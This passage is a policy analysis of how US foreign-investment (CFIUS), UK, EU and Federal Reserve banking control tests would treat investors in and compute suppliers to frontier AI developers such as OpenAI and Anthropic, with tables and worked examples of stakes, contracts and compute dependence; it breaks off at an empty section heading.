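The federal rule on foreign investment excludes a stake of up to 10% of the votes from review for control only if the investor holds it "solely for the purpose of passive investment", so 10% is not the safe limit that investors sometimes take it to be. An investor fails that condition by having any other purpose or by doing anything inconsistent with staying passive. In an example from the regulation, republished by CustomsMobile, negotiating the right to appoint a director is enough to fail.

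The investors with 7% and 9% in the earlier examples had control despite holding less than 10%. A stake above 10% falls outside the rule but does not automatically give control, as the 13% and 20% cases show. The percentage is therefore useful mainly for quickly clearing ordinary share purchases, such as a foreign pension fund buying 2% of Anthropic on the stock exchange.

A passive investor can also become active later. The Treasury's rules cover a change in a foreign investor's rights that could give it control or create a covered investment, even if it buys no more shares. For example, a foreign cloud company with a stake in a developer could face a review if it renegotiated its contract and gained a veto over the developer's other partners. UK merger law might not cover that change.

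### How the UK and the EU differ

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to every investor, including British ones. In December 2025, the EU agreed the terms of a revised screening regulation that requires all member states to screen foreign investments in certain sensitive sectors, including AI.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors covered | Foreign persons | Anyone | Investors from outside the EU, including through EU companies they control |
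| Lowest level that allows a review | Any stake that brings one of the listed rights in a sensitive business | Material influence over policy | Depends on the member state |
| When investors must file | Some deals involving critical technology or foreign governments | Crossing 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes in a company active in a listed sector | Set nationally, within common minimum rules |
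| Reviews after a deal closes | No fixed time limit if nobody filed | Usually up to five years, or six months after the government learns of the deal | At least 15 months in the Commission's original proposal |

The UK government can "call in" a deal that nobody had to report if the investor has gained material influence. The CMA uses the same low threshold, so a 15% stake with a board seat could be enough. The UK threshold is still higher than the American one for a covered investment, because an observer who learns a great deal about a model may have no influence over company policy.

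The UK law is broader in other ways. It covers foreign developers that do business or sell products in the UK, so the government could review a new American stake in Anthropic or OpenAI. It also covers purchases of assets, including intellectual property. In 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The law could also cover a licence to a developer's model weights.

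The compulsory filing rules apply less clearly to frontier developers. As first drafted in 2021, they covered AI used for identifying people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A general-purpose model can work in all of these areas, but it is unclear whether a company falls within the rules just because its customers might use its model that way.

EU governments make the final decision on each investment. The European Commission can give an opinion but cannot block the deal. Each government also sets its own thresholds. Germany examines purchases of at least 20% in certain AI companies, while France normally starts at 25%, or 10% if the company is listed. A foreign investor in a developer with offices in several EU countries may therefore have to file in one country but not another.

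### SoftBank's investment in OpenAI

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, has made one of the largest documented foreign investments in a frontier developer. In March 2025 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, of which other investors would provide $10 billion. It could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. It finished paying in December 2025 and then held about 11% of OpenAI. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion, which it expected to bring its stake to about 13%.

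SoftBank is a foreign person, and Japan is not one of the countries whose investors can be exempt from the rules on covered investments. If SoftBank's shares carry ordinary votes, its 13% stake is too large for the 10% rule. The regulation's example of an investor without control also has a 13% stake, along with a board seat. But the OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors, and neither OpenAI nor SoftBank has disclosed a right for SoftBank to appoint one.

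The condition on restructuring is the strongest disclosed evidence of power. A company's reorganisation is one of the ten important matters, and SoftBank could withhold up to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete one. A reviewer could argue that this gave SoftBank the power to "cause" the decision, although OpenAI had announced its plan to restructure in December 2024, three months before the agreement, and could have refused and accepted less money. The condition also ended once the restructuring was complete. It shows that SoftBank had bargaining power during 2025, but it is weaker evidence than a lasting veto would be.

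SoftBank also has a role in the Stargate data-centre venture. The founding announcement made SoftBank responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations, and named SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, as chairman. These roles are evidence of power over Stargate more than over OpenAI. They would matter for control of OpenAI if SoftBank could delay data centres that OpenAI could not replace, so a reviewer would need to see the venture's rules for approving spending.

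The disclosed rights probably do not give SoftBank control of OpenAI under the CFIUS test. Outsiders cannot tell whether SoftBank has made a covered investment. OpenAI is probably a sensitive business because of its users' data and perhaps its chip work. If so, the answer depends on whether SoftBank has a board observer, access to technical information about the chip, or a part in decisions about the chip or the users' data.

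#### What outsiders cannot know

The investment agreement would show most of SoftBank's rights, but it is not public. A prospectus for OpenAI's planned share offering might disclose some of them. It would be less likely to reveal CFIUS's view, because the law requires the committee to keep companies' filings confidential. CFIUS publishes annual statistics without naming the companies, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether it cleared a deal, imposed conditions or never reviewed it.

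Even less is known about Abu Dhabi's interest in Anthropic. Biddle (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* that the emirate owns part of the company and that Anthropic seldom acknowledges this publicly. The state-owned company ATIC bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX in 2024, and the state-backed fund MGX helped lead a funding round in February 2026. CFIUS can consider such stakes together if the same foreign government controls both investors. Two holdings that look small separately might then deserve a review, but only if they also came with votes, information or other rights. The public does not know what rights MGX received.

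Some companies seem to avoid the issue by turning investors away. The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms, including SpaceX* (2026) reports that Chinese investors could not buy into some public offerings, including that of SpaceX, which owns xAI. The control test does not explain the exclusion, because a buyer of a few ordinary shares would have no power over important matters and no access to technical information. The companies may be worried about political criticism or future rules. Regulators should not treat such a ban as evidence that small shareholders have influence.

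### What the test offers AI regulators

The CFIUS test is good at finding power that comes with a small stake. It covers contracts and vetoes, even without proof that anyone has used them. It also covers the people and information a developer needs to keep its models secure.

That breadth suits a test that only triggers a review, but it would make the test a poor basis for liability. An investor whose only power was to veto the dismissal of executives might be held liable for a release it could not stop.

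The lack of published reasoning is a more serious weakness. The CMA's decision on Microsoft and OpenAI is useful to other regulators even with its redactions, but CFIUS has published nothing comparable about an AI developer. CFIUS has good reason to protect trade secrets and intelligence, and its eight examples help with simple cases. But they do not cover a supplier with no votes and a contract worth tens of billions of dollars, and developers cannot learn from past cases how the committee would treat such a supplier. Anonymous summaries of its decisions would help without revealing much.

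The test also excludes Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they are American, although they have closer commercial ties to the leading developers than most foreign investors. Another regulator could apply the definition to domestic investors, but CFIUS cannot. The June order on Anthropic's models shows what the test misses by excluding these companies. Wheatley cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the Treasury Secretary and other officials to say that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information useful for cyberattacks. According to the presidential adviser David Sacks, the White House had asked Dario Amodei to fix or withdraw the model, and Amodei had declined.

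If these accounts are right, Amazon reported a security problem to the government and so helped bring about a withdrawal that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to make. Any company with access to the model could have reported the problem, so the episode is poor evidence that Amazon controls Anthropic. But a foreign investor with the same supply contracts and access to Anthropic's technology might have had to explain its rights to CFIUS, which Amazon did not have to do.

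## Applying the banking test

Unlike the CFIUS rules, US banking law applies to American investors as well as foreign ones. It also sets numerical thresholds for how much business a shareholder can do with a company before the stake and the business together suggest control. Dean Ball's draft AI statute borrows the banking law's structure, so AI developers may one day be subject to a version of it.

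### Why it matters who controls a bank

Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company that controls a bank becomes a bank holding company, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises it. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), the holding company must accept examinations, file regular financial reports, meet capital and liquidity requirements, and act as a source of financial strength for its bank. It also faces limits on its other businesses and on dealings between the bank and its affiliates.

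Congress wanted to keep banking separate from commerce. A carmaker that controlled a bank, for example, might press it to lend cheaply to people buying the carmaker's cars. Congress also wanted anyone who controlled a bank to have the money and competence to run it safely.

An AI regulator may also care about competence, because it will want whoever directs a developer to be able to keep dangerous models secure. But some of the banking test's strictness makes sense only as a way to keep commercial companies out of banking, and Congress has not tried to separate AI development from other business.

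### The three routes to control

According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, one company controls another if it does any of the following:

1. It owns, controls or can vote at least 25% of any class of the other company's voting securities.
2. It controls the election of a majority of the directors or trustees.
3. It exercises a "controlling influence" over management or policies, as determined by the Federal Reserve after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

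The words "any class" make the 25% rule broader than it looks. Suppose a company has 100 million ordinary shares and 100,000 preferred shares that elect one director. An investor with 25,000 of the preferred shares controls the company under this rule, even if it has no other votes.

Congress added the controlling-influence route in 1970 because companies could direct a bank while arranging their investments to stay below the other two thresholds. The Federal Reserve has interpreted it broadly. In a 1977 decision about a company called Patagonia, it relied on an older ruling that a party can have a controlling influence without always getting its way. In 1997 a federal appeals court required only "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank". Despite its name, a controlling influence is therefore closer to the UK's material influence than to de facto control.

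Several companies can control the same bank, even if one of them has a majority of the votes. When the Federal Reserve revised its rules, some commenters asked for an exception for investors when another shareholder had a much larger stake. The Federal Reserve refused, partly because an investor's status could then change whenever other people traded their shares. In the earlier example, Birch would therefore control Alder with 30% of the votes, even though the founders can outvote it. A regulator that wants to know who makes a developer's decisions would need to look beyond this test.

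### The presumptions in Regulation Y

For decades, investors had to work out what counted as a controlling influence from policy statements, individual decisions and conversations with Federal Reserve staff. In January 2020 the Federal Reserve adopted a much fuller set of rebuttable presumptions in Regulation Y, its rules for bank holding companies. These presumptions treat control as established unless the investor shows otherwise. The Federal Reserve Board postponed the effective date from 1 April 2020 to 30 September because of the pandemic.

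The table summarises the main presumptions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021). An investor is presumed to control a company if it has the stake at the top of a column and any one of the ties below it. Ties that count at a lower stake also count at a higher one.

| Tie to the company | 5% of any voting class | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | A quarter of the board, or directors who can make or block major decisions | More than a quarter of a committee that can bind the company, or a contested attempt to reach a quarter of the board | The chair of the board |
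| Shared executives | The chief executive, or two senior managers | Nothing further | One senior manager |
| Contracts | A right to restrict the company's decisions significantly | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| Business relationships | 10% of the company's annual revenues or expenses | 5%, or any business that is not on market terms | 2% |

On a board of seven, an investor with 5% of the votes could have one representative (14% of the seats) but not two (29%). A director generally counts as the investor's representative if the investor nominated them or employed them within the past two years. Unlike CFIUS, the Federal Reserve does not count non-voting observers.

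A senior manager is anyone with authority to take part in major policymaking, whatever their title. At an AI developer, that could include a chief scientist who decides which models to train.

The Federal Reserve first proposed to count business relationships that were important to either the investor or the company it might control. After objections, it kept only those that were important to the company, reasoning that an investor that depends on a company has a motive to influence it but not necessarily the means. If a cloud provider has built data centres for one AI developer, its need for that customer is likewise weak evidence that it controls the developer.

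#### Presumptions that do not depend on votes

Three other presumptions can apply to an investor with few votes or none:

- **Total equity.** The investor holds at least a third of the company's equity, counting voting and non-voting shares together.
- **Management contracts.** An agreement lets the investor direct the company's general management, overall operations or core business decisions, or gives it significant influence over them.
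- **Accounting consolidation.** The investor includes the company in its own consolidated accounts under US accounting rules.

Accounting consolidation is the easiest of these to check, because auditors have already done much of the work. It usually follows from majority ownership, but it can also apply where one company has a large financial exposure to another and the power to direct the activities that most affect the other's results. Some commenters objected that accountants wrote the consolidation standards for a different purpose. The law firm Covington considered this presumption substantially stricter than the Federal Reserve's earlier practice.

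An investor can also keep influence over a company after selling shares in it. If an investor controlled a company through votes or board elections in the past two years and still holds at least 15% of a voting class, the Federal Reserve generally presumes that the investor remains in control. This presumption doesn't apply if an unaffiliated party holds at least half of every voting class.

#### Protection for small holders

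The Act presumes that an investor with less than 5% of the votes does not have control. Regulation Y extends this presumption to investors with less than 10% of every voting class, if no presumption of control applies to them. A court applying the Act also generally cannot decide that an investor had control at a time when it held less than 5%, unless the Federal Reserve had already found a controlling influence.

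The two presumptions can conflict. An investor with 4% of the votes and 40% of the equity is presumed not to have control under the statute but is presumed to have it under the regulation. Commenters raised concerns about removing the regulation's protection from investors with so few votes, but the Federal Reserve adopted the provision as proposed.

#### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The presumptions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control proceedings* were the same in February 2026 as in the 2021 edition, and the Federal Reserve does not appear to have amended them since. It has proposed changes to a related rule, Regulation O, which limits banks' loans to their own executives, directors and main shareholders, and to companies those people control. Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve proposes comprehensive modernization of Regulation O* describes a complete rewrite, and the Federal Reserve Board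 (2026) extended the comment period to 4 November. The proposal should not affect the control test, because the 2020 presumptions do not apply to Regulation O.

### A supplier with five possible stakes

Suppose a supplier accounts for 8% of a company's annual expenses. The company has one class of voting shares, and the supplier has no directors, shared executives or special contractual rights. The result depends on how many votes the supplier holds.

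| Supplier's votes | Result | Rule that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | Presumption of no control | The statute's protection for holders below 5% |
| 8% | Presumption of no control | Regulation Y's protection below 10%, since business of 8% falls short of the 10% needed at this stake |
| 12% | Presumption of control | At least 10% of the votes and 5% of expenses |
| 18% | Presumption of control | At least 15% of the votes and 2% of expenses |
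| 26% | Control | The statute's 25% rule, regardless of the business relationship |

With a 12% or 18% stake, the supplier could try to show that it has no controlling influence, but not with a 26% stake, which the statute treats as control in itself.

The supplier could also escape the presumption by doing less business with the company. If it held 12% of the votes and accounted for 4% of expenses, neither presumption would apply. The Federal Reserve could still find control on the facts, but it has said it generally doesn't expect to do so unless one of its presumptions applies.

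The answer can also change without anyone trading a share or signing a contract. Suppose a supplier holds 8% of the company's votes and receives $80 million of the $1 billion the company spends each year, or 8% of its spending. If the company cuts its other costs and its total spending falls to $800 million, the same $80 million becomes 10%, and the supplier would now face a presumption of control.

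Once the supplier holds at least 5% of a voting class, the Federal Reserve normally counts shares owned by the supplier's directors, senior managers, controlling shareholders and their immediate families as part of the supplier's stake. If the supplier had 8% and its chief executive owned another 3%, the stake would count as 11%, which together with the supplier's 8% of expenses would be enough for a presumption of control. If the supplier had 4.9%, the chief executive's shares would not be added under this rule.

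### Non-voting and convertible shares

To count as non-voting under Regulation Y, shares must be an essentially passive investment and must not let their holder vote for directors. They can still carry votes on changes that would significantly harm the shares themselves, such as creating a new class with a better claim on the company's assets. A company's label for its shares therefore doesn't determine whether they count as non-voting.

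If an investor can convert a security into voting shares, the Federal Reserve generally treats the conversion as having already happened. It also assumes that nobody else converts. Suppose a company has 100 million voting shares, and an investor owns 4 million of them plus notes that it can convert into 8 million more. The Federal Reserve counts 12 million shares out of 108 million, or 11.1%. This puts the investor over the 10% threshold, even though its existing shares alone would leave it below 5%.

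The test makes an exception for shares that can never vote in the investor's hands and gain votes only after certain kinds of sale. The investor can sell them back to the company, in a widespread public offering, in pieces that give no buyer 2% or more of a voting class, or to a buyer that would have a majority of every voting class even without the shares. These limits prevent an investor from selling a block of votes to a buyer of its choice. They would matter for stock such as Anthropic's Class N, which generally gains votes when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

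#### How losses can inflate an investor's share of equity

Non-voting shares also count towards the one-third limit on total equity. The Federal Reserve reasons that companies listen to their largest owners even when those owners cannot vote. A company may need more money from them later, and other investors may take it as a bad sign if a large holder sells.

The calculation uses the company's accounts, so it can give odd results for a business with heavy losses. Suppose a developer has raised $900 million by selling preferred shares and $300 million by selling common shares, and has since lost $600 million, leaving $600 million of equity. The formula deducts the losses from the common shareholders' part, so an investor with a quarter of the preferred shares still has $225 million. That is 37.5% of the remaining equity, enough for a presumption of control, although the investor supplied less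 than 19% of the money raised.

Commenters warned about this effect on start-ups and asked for an exemption. The Federal Reserve largely kept the formula, but the agency can now leave out shares that work like debt, and an investor has to repeat the calculation only when it acquires more equity. Many AI developers have lost large sums while growing, so an AI regulator would do better to use a different measure, such as each investor's share of the company's value at the last funding round.

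### Contracts that limit a company's decisions

A contract can trigger a presumption of control if the investor has at least 5% of a class of the company's voting securities and the contract gives it a "limiting contractual right", meaning a right to significantly restrict the company's discretion over its operations and policies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* gives examples of rights that do and do not qualify, and the table compares some of them.

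| Subject | Usually a limiting right | Usually not |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A ban on entering new lines of business | A right to be consulted from time to time |
| New financing | A veto over more debt or junior shares | A veto over shares that rank ahead of the investor's own |
| Finances | A limit on spending, or a required level of debt | A right to the reports that ordinary shareholders receive |
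| Sales | A veto over a merger or the sale of assets | A right of first refusal when another shareholder sells |
| Charter | A general veto over changes | A veto that only protects the investor |

Restrictions on hiring, dismissing or paying a senior manager also generally count. The investor in CFIUS's example, who has a 9% stake and a veto over dismissing executives, would therefore face a presumption of control under the banking test too.

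CFIUS treats a veto on selling all of a company's assets as an ordinary protection for a minority investor, whereas the Federal Reserve lists restrictions on asset sales among the rights that can signal control.

Under these examples, regulators would treat differently some cloud contract terms that the FTC found together in the partnerships it studied. A right to be consulted about important decisions would generally not count toward control. The restriction on when a developer could release a model on its own service probably would, because it limits an operational decision. Exclusivity that prevented a developer from buying compute elsewhere probably would too, for the same reason.

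Lenders often impose restrictions of this kind, such as a cap on further borrowing. The Federal Reserve accepts that these terms are normal in loans, so they create no presumption of control when the lender has no shares. They do create one if the lender or one of its subsidiaries also has 5% of the votes. Some commenters thought this unfair to lenders using standard contracts. The Federal Reserve replied that a restriction gives its holder the same power whether or not it is standard, which is a good answer if the aim is to measure power.

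### The case for using this design

The Federal Reserve wrote the presumptions down mainly for the sake of predictability. Randal Quarles, then its vice chair for supervision, said the old framework had developed through a "Delphic and hermetic process", according to Manatt's *Passive-Aggressive*. His criticism is credible because he had good reason to defend the Fed's past practice.

An investor can now check most of the presumptions against share registers, contracts and annual accounts before signing anything. A regulator can do the same without first reading years of internal emails, which the CMA had to do for Microsoft and OpenAI. This would suit AI developers, whose deals can change several times during one investigation.

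The design also weighs ownership and trade together. A supplier that provides 8% of a company's purchases has some bargaining power, and a shareholder with 12% of its votes has some influence. A party that is both can use each relationship to get what it wants from the other. Competition authorities also recognise this, as the European Commission did in Sollac/BAMESA, but they have published no scale for it.

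### The case against it

Investors can see from published thresholds exactly how much influence they can have without consequences. Formal control proceedings are rare, according to the law firm Goodwin (2019), because investors treat the presumptions as firm limits and structure their deals to stay below them. This can still serve the rule's purpose, because an investor that gives up a board seat to stay below a threshold has less influence.

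The test fails when an investor collects several kinds of influence and keeps each just below its limit. Suppose a supplier holds 9% of a company's votes, accounts for 9% of its expenses, and has one of five board seats and one employee in senior management. No presumption of control applies, because the test compares each tie separately with the voting stake. The supplier also benefits from the presumption of no control, though it probably has more influence than one with 12% of the votes, 5% of expenses and no other ties. The Federal Reserve can look at the whole relationship, but it has made clear that it will seldom go beyond its list of presumptions.

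Other critics think the test is too strict. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve's Final Rule on Control* points out that investors above 5% could lose flexibility they had under the informal system, especially if the new presumptions prove as hard to rebut as the old ones. The law firm Troutman (2020) warned that the rule might discourage banks from investing in financial-technology companies. Federal Financial Analytics' *BHC/Bank Control Criteria* (2020) expected such alliances to become easier, as long as the bank's stake was not large and it did not want to be a major customer. The customer condition would be hard for many AI partnerships to meet, since the investor is often a major customer or supplier.

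#### Figures set for banks

The percentages are the weakest part of the test when it is applied to AI developers. Some commenters wanted the business thresholds raised from 10%, 5% and 2% to 50%, 33% and 25%. Under those thresholds, the supplier in the worked example would have faced no presumption of control at 12% or 18% of the votes. The Federal Reserve kept its figures because it considered them reasonable and generally consistent with its past practice. That practice came from supervising banks, and the commenters mostly wanted more freedom to invest, so neither set of figures is good evidence of what the thresholds should be for AI developers.

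A developer's main compute supplier will often account for far more than 10% of its expenses. The sliding scale would then have almost no effect, because any such supplier would be presumed to control the developer once it held 5% of the votes. But a supplier with no votes and less than a third of the equity would not be presumed to control the developer, even if it provided all of the developer's compute, unless it also managed the developer or consolidated its accounts.

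The Federal Reserve addressed a version of this problem in a footnote, where it reserved the right to raise concerns about a business relationship that is hard to replace and necessary for a company's core functions. This criterion fits reliance on scarce computing power better than any of the percentages do, so an AI regulator should give it more prominence.

Annual expenses also lag behind changes in a developer's dependence on its suppliers. The Federal Reserve generally expects companies to use the income statement for the previous financial year. A contract signed this year for ten times as much compute would not appear in it, and chips that the developer buys outright become an expense only gradually, as they lose value. A regulator could also count signed commitments, or measure each supplier's share of the developer's training compute.

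Legislators could keep the structure of the banking test and choose figures that suit their own purpose. The Federal Reserve itself does not use the test for every rule. Some commenters asked it to apply the same presumptions to Regulation O and to the law requiring notice of changes in bank ownership. Others objected that such a notice is a one-time filing, whereas becoming a bank holding company brings permanent supervision. The Federal Reserve did not extend the presumptions to those other rules because they address different concerns.

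An AI statute that borrows the phrase "controlling influence" should specify whether the banking precedents and percentages also apply. If they do, a cloud company that holds 12% of a developer's votes and accounts for 8% of its expenses could count as the developer's affiliate.

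## Weighing dependence on money and computing power

The banking test counts a supplier's share of a developer's expenses, which measures how much business the two companies do together. A regulator also needs to know three things this share doesn't show before it can treat a supply contract as evidence of control: what the developer would lose if the supplier stopped delivering chips, how soon the developer could replace them, and whether the supplier could bear the consequences of stopping.

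### How a supplier or funder can apply pressure

A supplier can deliberately deliver computing power late. A cloud company that trains its own models always has another use for its chips, and Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Deliberate delay is hard to prove because chip shortages also cause delays. A regulator could compare what the developer received with what the supplier's own teams and other customers received in the same months.

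A supplier can also use its prices to gain power over a developer. The FTC staff found that some cloud companies gave their AI partners much larger discounts than certain advertised discounts, though staff could not compare them with those in other private deals. Suppose a developer pays $6 billion for compute that would cost $10 billion at list price. If the supplier withdrew the discount at renewal, the bill would rise by two-thirds without any cut in supply.

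Exclusivity strengthens both kinds of pressure, because the developer has no second supplier. A consent right is more direct, since it lets a supplier block a deal with a rival without making a threat. A threat not to renew works best near the end of a contract, but if new capacity takes two years to arrange, the threat can work two years before the contract expires.

A funder that pays in stages can hold back the next payment. The power this gives it depends on who decides whether the developer has met the conditions. The funder has little discretion if the condition is a revenue figure in audited accounts, but it can decide almost as it likes if the condition is "satisfactory progress".

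The FTC report is the best evidence of which rights suppliers have obtained. In January 2024 the Commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information, and the report draws on what the companies sent up to September 2024. Besides the exclusivity, consultation and spending terms described earlier, staff found agreements to share revenue and at least one partnership in which the companies could exchange engineers. At least one cloud company could see its partner's confidential revenue and customer numbers. That would make a supplier's pressure more effective, because a supplier that knows a developer's finances can judge what the developer will accept.

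The report is weaker evidence about how suppliers used these rights. Staff noted that the companies had exercised them to different extents, but the public version hides most of the names and details. The report is also not a legal finding, and Commissioners Andrew N. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak disagreed with part of it (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

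### When dependence becomes leverage

A supplier has real leverage over a developer if its withdrawal would stop the developer from training or selling its models, and if the developer could not replace it before the notice period ended. The developer is exposed for the time it needs to find a replacement, minus the notice it would get. For example, a developer that needs 15 months to replace a supplier and would get six months' notice is exposed for nine months. A developer that rents a fifth of its chips from one company and could replace them within a month has only an ordinary reliance on that company.

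A threat to cut off the developer is also credible only if the supplier can bear the resulting losses. A cloud company that would lose its largest customer, and perhaps much of the value of its shares in that customer, may prefer to give way.

Leverage can also be temporary. SoftBank's ability to reduce its investment in OpenAI ended when OpenAI restructured, whereas a developer that has to ask the same supplier for more chips every year remains dependent on it. A supplier's leverage points towards control only if the supplier can use it to change which models the developer trains, when the developer releases them, or which partners it works with. Charging more during a shortage does not point towards control, because any seller might do that.

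### What to measure

| Measure | How to find it | What suggests lasting leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | Count the working chips from each supplier, separately for training models and for serving them to users | The developer could not do both without one supplier |
| Contract length and exit terms | Read the full contracts, including the renewal clauses | The supplier could leave sooner than the developer could replace it |
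| Time and cost of moving | Study past moves, or ask for a trial with one model | Moving would take longer than the notice period |
| Cash reserves | Divide cash by the payments due each month | The developer needs the supplier's next payment to cover its bills |
| Other offers | Ask for written offers with prices and delivery dates | Nobody else could deliver enough in time |
| The supplier's own dependence | Find the developer's share of the supplier's sales, and what the chips would earn elsewhere | The supplier could quickly rent the chips to somebody else |

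Contract values are a poor substitute for a count of working chips. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity that a developer has contracted from capacity that has power, permits and a connection. Contract values can also mislead regulators about which supplier a developer depends on most. Anthropic has promised to spend more with Google than with Amazon, yet it called Amazon's cloud its "primary cloud provider and training partner" in a statement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

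A long contract prevents the developer from leaving its supplier, but it may also help the developer keep a supplier that wants to leave. A regulator therefore has to read each side's exit rights separately.

Moving to another cloud can be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to transfer its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggested to FTC staff that the work was still going on 17 months later. Software written for one kind of chip often doesn't run on another. At the time of the study, Amazon's and Google's own chips were available only through their clouds, so a developer that used them couldn't have changed clouds without also changing chips.

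Anthropic is probably better prepared. Forlini reports that the company spent years building software that divides its work among Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD chips. A regulator could test this by asking how long Anthropic took to move its last large model from one kind of chip to another.

### A worked example

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, has grown and now rents 100 units of compute. Birch supplies 50 units, a company called Maple supplies 30, and Rowan supplies 20. Alder needs 45 units to serve its customers and 35 to train its next model in 100 days. It uses the other 20 for research it could postpone. Every unit can do any of these jobs.

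| Supplier that withdraws | Units left | Units for training after serving customers | Length of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan | 80 | 35 | 100 days |
| Maple | 70 | 25 | 140 days |
| Birch | 50 | 5 | 700 days |

Alder could lose any one of them and keep serving its customers. Losing Maple would delay the next model by 40 days, while losing Birch would in practice stop the training.

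Birch has to give six months' notice, and Alder would need 15 months to obtain 30 replacement units and adapt its software to them, so Alder would be unable to train a competitive model for nine months. Alder has $5 billion in cash. If it had to pay $3 billion in advance for the new chips and lost $100 million a month during the gap, it would still have $1.1 billion when the gap ended. It would therefore survive, but the delay might reduce its value by, say, $10 billion.

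Birch would lose money too. Alder pays it $4 billion a year, so if Birch took three months to find new customers, it would lose $1 billion in sales. If Birch also owned 30% of Alder, the value of its stake would fall by $3 billion. Birch would probably not accept a combined loss of $4 billion to win a small price rise. It might accept that loss to stop Alder from moving its best model to a rival cloud, if the move would cost Birch even more.

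If Maple had promised to deliver another 30 units within five months of a request, and Alder's software already ran on Maple's chips, Alder could replace Birch before Birch's notice period ended. Birch would still supply half of Alder's compute, but threatening to leave would give it little influence over Alder.

### Anthropic's suppliers and their money

Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about $100 billion more than the rough figure Mowshowitz gave in October. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

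The total combines very different promises. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amended minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the end dates, exit terms and financing in the October filing.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | How Anthropic can leave | The supplier's money |
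|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, through July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix | Bought about $10 billion of shares in 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, through April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix | Bought about $5 billion of shares in 2026 and offered up to $15 billion more |
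| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, through May 2033 | After a similar breach, or for some capacity that Microsoft does not deliver | Owns shares |
| SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 | None reported |

Anthropic owes the three cloud companies their minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. If it ran short of money, the suppliers could gain power over it by asking for concessions in return for more time to pay. But the $131 billion that Anthropic held in October would cover its payments for the first 12 months almost twice over, even with no revenue. The payments then grow to an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, if the $451.6 billion includes the first year. At that rate, the same cash would last about 13 months.

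Anthropic can also raise money from investors who don't sell it chips. Its public offering in November was the largest on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

#### Google's revenue targets

Google can defer part of its further financing if Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months misses a target. If Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons and missed the target as a result, Google could defer that money just when the delay had reduced Anthropic's income, even if Google had no opinion on the delay. A safety regulator should therefore treat a revenue condition as a possible influence on releases.

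The effect is probably weak for now. By 30 June Anthropic had not used any of the $20 billion, which is small compared with its cash, and it told investors that it had exceeded such revenue targets in the past. Google also bought some shares alongside the public offering, under an option that reduces the amount available by up to $10 billion. Rijo puts the funding tied to revenue targets at $30 billion, which presumably includes the $10 billion of shares that Google had already bought. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't tell how large a fall in revenue would trigger the condition.

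#### Amazon's milestones and its ownership cap

Amazon's further $15 billion becomes available $5 billion at a time, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity under the two companies' contracts. If those milestones depend on how fast Amazon delivers chips, Amazon could delay the funding by delivering chips more slowly. A regulator would need the unredacted contract to check whether the milestones depend on deliveries.

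Zinner reports that the agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but that each investor can waive its own cap. This may explain why Anthropic projected a 14.7% stake for Amazon. Because Amazon can waive its cap, the cap isn't a passivity commitment. When the cap prevents Amazon from converting a loan into shares, Amazon keeps an interest-free loan. It held $6.2 billion of older loans of this kind, and when they fall due it can deduct them from money it owes Anthropic.

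#### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for the chips that an Anthropic subsidiary leases from it. According to Rijo, Anthropic can use the notes only to pay that rent. Unlike money from ordinary shareholders, this funding makes Anthropic more dependent on the company that provides it, because Anthropic can't spend it on equipment from Broadcom's competitors.

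The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. If a $1 billion note stayed unpaid for five years, Anthropic would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%. The higher rate gives Anthropic a strong reason to avoid a breach, so a regulator should check which of its decisions could count as a breach.

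#### SpaceXAI's short notice

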